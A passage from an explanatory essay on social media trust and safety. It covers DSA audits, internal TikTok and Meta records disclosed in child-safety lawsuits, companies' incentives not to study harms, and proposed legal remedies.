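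The audits have a similar limitation. Auditors aren't supposed to decide what a platform's rules on lawful speech should be. One told Keller that he asks what process and data a company used to make a rule, not whether the rule is right. Keller's example is the famous photograph of a naked, burned girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A platform could have an excellent process for deciding whether to allow it and still make a bad decision.

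Some practitioners agree with her. A moderator at a smaller platform told Keller that her team spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Another said the new procedures left little room for "blue-sky thinking", because even a modest experiment had to go through a slow internal process. Others expected regulators to focus on how quickly teams resolve complaints, which is easy to measure but can reward the wrong behaviour.

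Suppose a reviewer at the photo app gets 95 easy reports that take a minute each and five possible threats that take 20 minutes each. She averages just under two minutes per report. If she spends only two minutes on each threat, her average falls to about one minute, so her team's figures improve by nearly half even though the most dangerous cases get a tenth of the time.

Supporters of regulation reply that without a legal duty, the work may get neither money nor attention. Safety staff at TrustCon and the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study both found that companies listened more once a law was involved. Evidence from a 2026 trial shows how little a company may otherwise spend. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Instagram moved nine employees to its well-being team in 2019 in response to concerns about bad experiences. California Insider reported that Arturo Béjar,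 the team's former consultant, called it "tragically understaffed" and said managers often moved its few members to higher priorities elsewhere. Under the DSA, an auditor or regulator could ask the board whether nine people were adequate.

Keller accepts much of this. She writes that companies should be accountable to the public, and that outsiders can't supervise them without standardised records. She also reports that the first audits transformed some trust and safety teams and changed how companies allocated staff and money. But she complains that the resources went to procedures instead of decisions about posts.

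Both sides rely on what a small number of people told a writer or researcher, and both could be right. If a law gets a team ten new colleagues and six of them write reports, the team still gains four people for other work. A small company fares worse if it can't afford to hire anyone and has to move people from investigations to paperwork. The DSA may also help settle the question, because it requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Researchers could then test whether harm falls in the languages where staffing rises. They couldn't make that comparison with X's figures after the 2022 cuts.

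### What TikTok's staff wrote

When someone sues a company, its lawyers may have to hand over internal records, a process called discovery. The records often stay secret until a judge unseals them. A record shows what an employee wrote, though many people read it as proof of wrongdoing. The people suing make allegations about what the record means, and a judge or jury makes findings after hearing both sides.

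Bell's *Employees Warned TikTok About Child Exploitation, Court Documents Show* (2026) reported on 20 October that TikTok was facing hundreds of lawsuits over its safety record. The state of Utah had earlier obtained records that give examples of such employee warnings. Utah sued TikTok over LIVE, a feature that lets people broadcast video and receive virtual gifts with a cash value. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025) lists previously secret passages of its complaint.

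| When | What TikTok's records said, as Utah quotes or describes them | What Utah alleges about the company's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | A senior employee wrote that TikTok had "very limited options" to protect minors on LIVE and should consider blocking users aged 13 to 15. | TikTok never blocked them. |
| Early 2022 | An investigation called Project Meramec found that 112,000 users aged 13 to 15 had hosted broadcasts in January alone, although they were under the minimum age. | TikTok assessed how "valuable" its hosts aged 16 and 17 were before deciding whether to raise the minimum age to 18. |
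| 2023 | Compliance teams reported "major money laundering criminal patterns" on LIVE. | TikTok still refused to monitor suspicious payments in real time. |

TikTok shared Project Meramec's results at an internal "Safety Summit" in May 2022, so the warning reached well beyond the people who wrote it. The investigation also found that sexual content in exchange for gifts did well on most of the company's measures of success, and that the recommendation system promoted it. LIVE is therefore a particularly severe case of the "North Star" problem, because safety staff have to argue against a feature that looks successful by most of those measures.

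TikTok said in a statement about the Utah case that it had "industry-leading policies and measures" to protect teenagers and that it removed broadcasts that broke its rules, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Knew Live Video Feature ‘Groomed’ Minors, Utah AG Claims* (2025). It did raise the minimum age for hosts to 18 in late 2022. When a different complaint exposed its research in 2024, a spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks" misleading material, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

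Utah chose the quotations, and its summary is more dramatic than its details. The state says at the start of the complaint that hundreds of thousands of children aged 13 to 15 were getting around the age limit to host broadcasts, but later gives a figure of 112,000 for one month. Both could be true, since other children may have hosted in other months. Utah makes the claim that TikTok never blocked younger viewers partly "on information and belief", the same cautious phrase plaintiffs used in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. But accusing Utah of cherry-picking is a weak answer to the June 2021 memo, whose author proposed a specific precaution for a specific reason. TikTok could rebut the allegation by showing what it did instead.

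### The cases against Meta and other platforms

Thousands of families, school districts and state attorneys general are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in a federal court in California. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs focus on features the companies designed, such as notifications, endless feeds and recommendations, instead of what users posted.

Part of a brief from the plaintiffs became public in November 2025. It quotes testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, that Instagram suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only on the 17th violation. She called this "a very, very high strike threshold" by the industry's standards. KGUN 9's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms* reports the companies' replies. Meta said the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed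 opinions" and that it had made real changes, including special accounts for teenagers. Snap said the allegations misrepresented its platform, and Google has called such claims "simply not true".

Jayakumar's testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous chat message because she gave it under oath and knew the job. It also includes a number that Meta could confirm or correct, and a general reply about misleading quotes does neither.

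Norring (2026) attached more records, internal documents from four companies, to her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Bridgette Norring campaigns for stricter laws because her son died from a counterfeit pill bought from a dealer he met on Snapchat. In one document from 2021, a Snap employee asked why reviewers weren't escalating posts that clearly involved children under the minimum age. The reply was that there would be "a ton of content" and that trust and safety couldn't take it on. Norring selected the documents to make a case, but this one is hard to read in an innocent way. It shows that Snap set its escalation rule by how many staff it had rather than how serious the problem was.

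*KGM v. Meta and Google* was the first case about social media addiction to reach an American jury. In 2026 the Los Angeles jury found for the plaintiff, according to Lanier (2026), one of her lawyers. The verdict is a jury's finding rather than one side's claim, but it concerns one person's injuries, so it doesn't decide the thousands of other cases or establish that every quoted memo means what the plaintiffs say.

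Figures cited in court cases can also differ from those in the original records. California Insider, reporting on the 2026 testimony, said that 60% of Instagram users in a 2021 survey had been bullied in the past week. Meta's slides from that year's survey show far lower figures for bullying, at least among users aged 13 to 15. The 60% may combine several kinds of bad experience. The original record is a better source for how common a harm is.

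In such cases, a company can cite its safety staff as evidence that it took care, while plaintiffs can use memos by the same staff to show that it knew of the risks. In January 2026, before a trial, Meta defended itself partly by pointing out that it hires child safety experts and reports cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to Education Week (2026).

### The incentive not to know

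A company may prefer not to study a harm if a written warning would prove that the company knew about it. The clearest examples in Norring's documents concern children under 13. A US privacy law restricts what a general-audience service may do once it actually knows that a user is under 13, so asking about age can create legal duties.

In 2020 Meta employees discussed which age options to offer in a survey. One had received "a hard no" to including an "other" category, because anyone who chose it would by definition be under 13. Another understood that they couldn't ask whether people were under 13 because "we'd have to delete their account". In 2021 a researcher left 10- to 12-year-olds out of a study, partly because of "risks of disclosure", while noting that children of that age were definitely on Instagram. These employees had concluded that it was safer not to count the young children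 the law was meant to protect, though their understanding of the rules wasn't necessarily company policy.

The same incentive can apply to any harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the photo app's friend suggestions help adults find children to groom. A study would cost $1 million and a redesign $50 million. If the harm exists and leads to a lawsuit, the company expects to pay $30 million without prior knowledge of the harm, or $200 million if it knew and did nothing.

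| Choice | Expected cost if ignorance is a partial defence | Expected cost if failing to look costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the harm | $6 million | $20 million |
| Study it, and redesign the app if the harm is real | $11 million | $11 million |
| Study it, and do nothing | $41 million | $41 million |

When ignorance is a partial defence, the cheapest choice for a company is not to look for dangers, even though looking would protect children. Heavier damages for ignoring a known danger would make this worse, because they would raise the cost of finding a danger and ignoring it, while not looking would stay as cheap as before.

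Companies still have some reasons to look for dangers in their products. In many negligence cases, plaintiffs can win by showing that a company should have known about a danger. Research can also help a company in court if it shows that a feature is safe, or that staff found a problem and fixed it quickly. A company that knows nothing about its users' bad experiences will have trouble keeping those users.

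Individual employees can face a smaller version of this choice. In August 2026 two senators wrote to TikTok about an experiment on its recommendations that had included minors, and demanded the names of every employee who had known about it, according to Fortune (2026). Asking for names is a sensible way to find out who approved the experiment, but it could also lead staff to avoid reading about their colleagues' experiments, or to raise concerns by phone instead of in writing.

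### Meta's virtual-reality research

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about children who use the company's virtual-reality headsets. At a later hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn said they had testified under oath that Meta suppressed research on child safety, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The two researchers were part of a group of current and former employees who gave documents to Congress. The group alleged that after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking studies of young people's safety. It also said that lawyers had suggested doing sensitive research under legal privilege, which would make it harder for a court to obtain.

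Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered staff to delete the recording and the written record of what the teenager had said.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the group had combined a few examples to fit a false story. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies since the start of 2022 on social issues connected with its virtual-reality division, including young people's safety, and that privacy law required it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent.

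The figure of 180 is reasonable evidence against the claim that Meta stopped all such research. It doesn't address the main allegation, because a study can go ahead after a lawyer has removed its most important question. Lawyers have proper reasons to review research on children, who can't consent as adults can, and to stop a researcher with no legal training from calling something "illegal". An outsider could judge the dispute better by comparing the researchers' original proposals with the versions Meta approved. Even if privacy law required staff to delete the boy's words, they could have kept an anonymous note that a family had reported adults propositioning a young child.

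### How to make companies look

One remedy is to make research compulsory. The DSA partly does this by requiring a company to identify its risks, but the company chooses its own methods and can rely on data it already has. The 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* makes a similar criticism of Britain's code, which doesn't always require the largest and riskiest companies to include the results of product tests in their assessments.

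A regulator could go further and specify the questions. For example, it could require every large platform to ask a random sample of teenagers each year whether they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, a question Instagram asked in 2021, and to publish the answers. A company that asks now may look worse than a rival that doesn't, and a common survey would remove that disadvantage. Keller's objection applies here too, since companies might focus on whatever the survey measured. But reducing unwanted advances to children is a better goal than shortening turnaround times.

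Staff also need protection when they report that someone has stopped or rewritten their research. Most whistleblower laws don't cover these reports if no law was broken. It would also help to protect the records. The DSA's three-year retention rule covers the documents behind a risk assessment, and a broader rule could require companies to keep rejected proposals and earlier drafts, with children's personal details removed.

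Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of finding a problem. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies won't be afraid to make repairs. The study that led to the repair often has no such protection. A law could keep a study out of court if the company fixed the problem within, say, 90 days. But people hurt before the repair might lose their best evidence, so a fair law would have to compensate them in some other way.

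Liability for failing to investigate harms would change the incentive most directly. In the photo app example, studying the harm becomes cheaper once the expected damages for not studying it exceed $55 million. Norring argues that the biggest companies treat regulators' fines as a cost of doing business but fear discovery and a public trial, which suggests that private lawsuits could enforce a duty to investigate better than a regulator. But after a tragedy, almost any study can seem like one the company obviously should have done, and a start-up can't investigate every way someone might misuse its product. A workable rule would probably apply only to large companies and to serious harms that their own staff, users or outside researchers had already reported.
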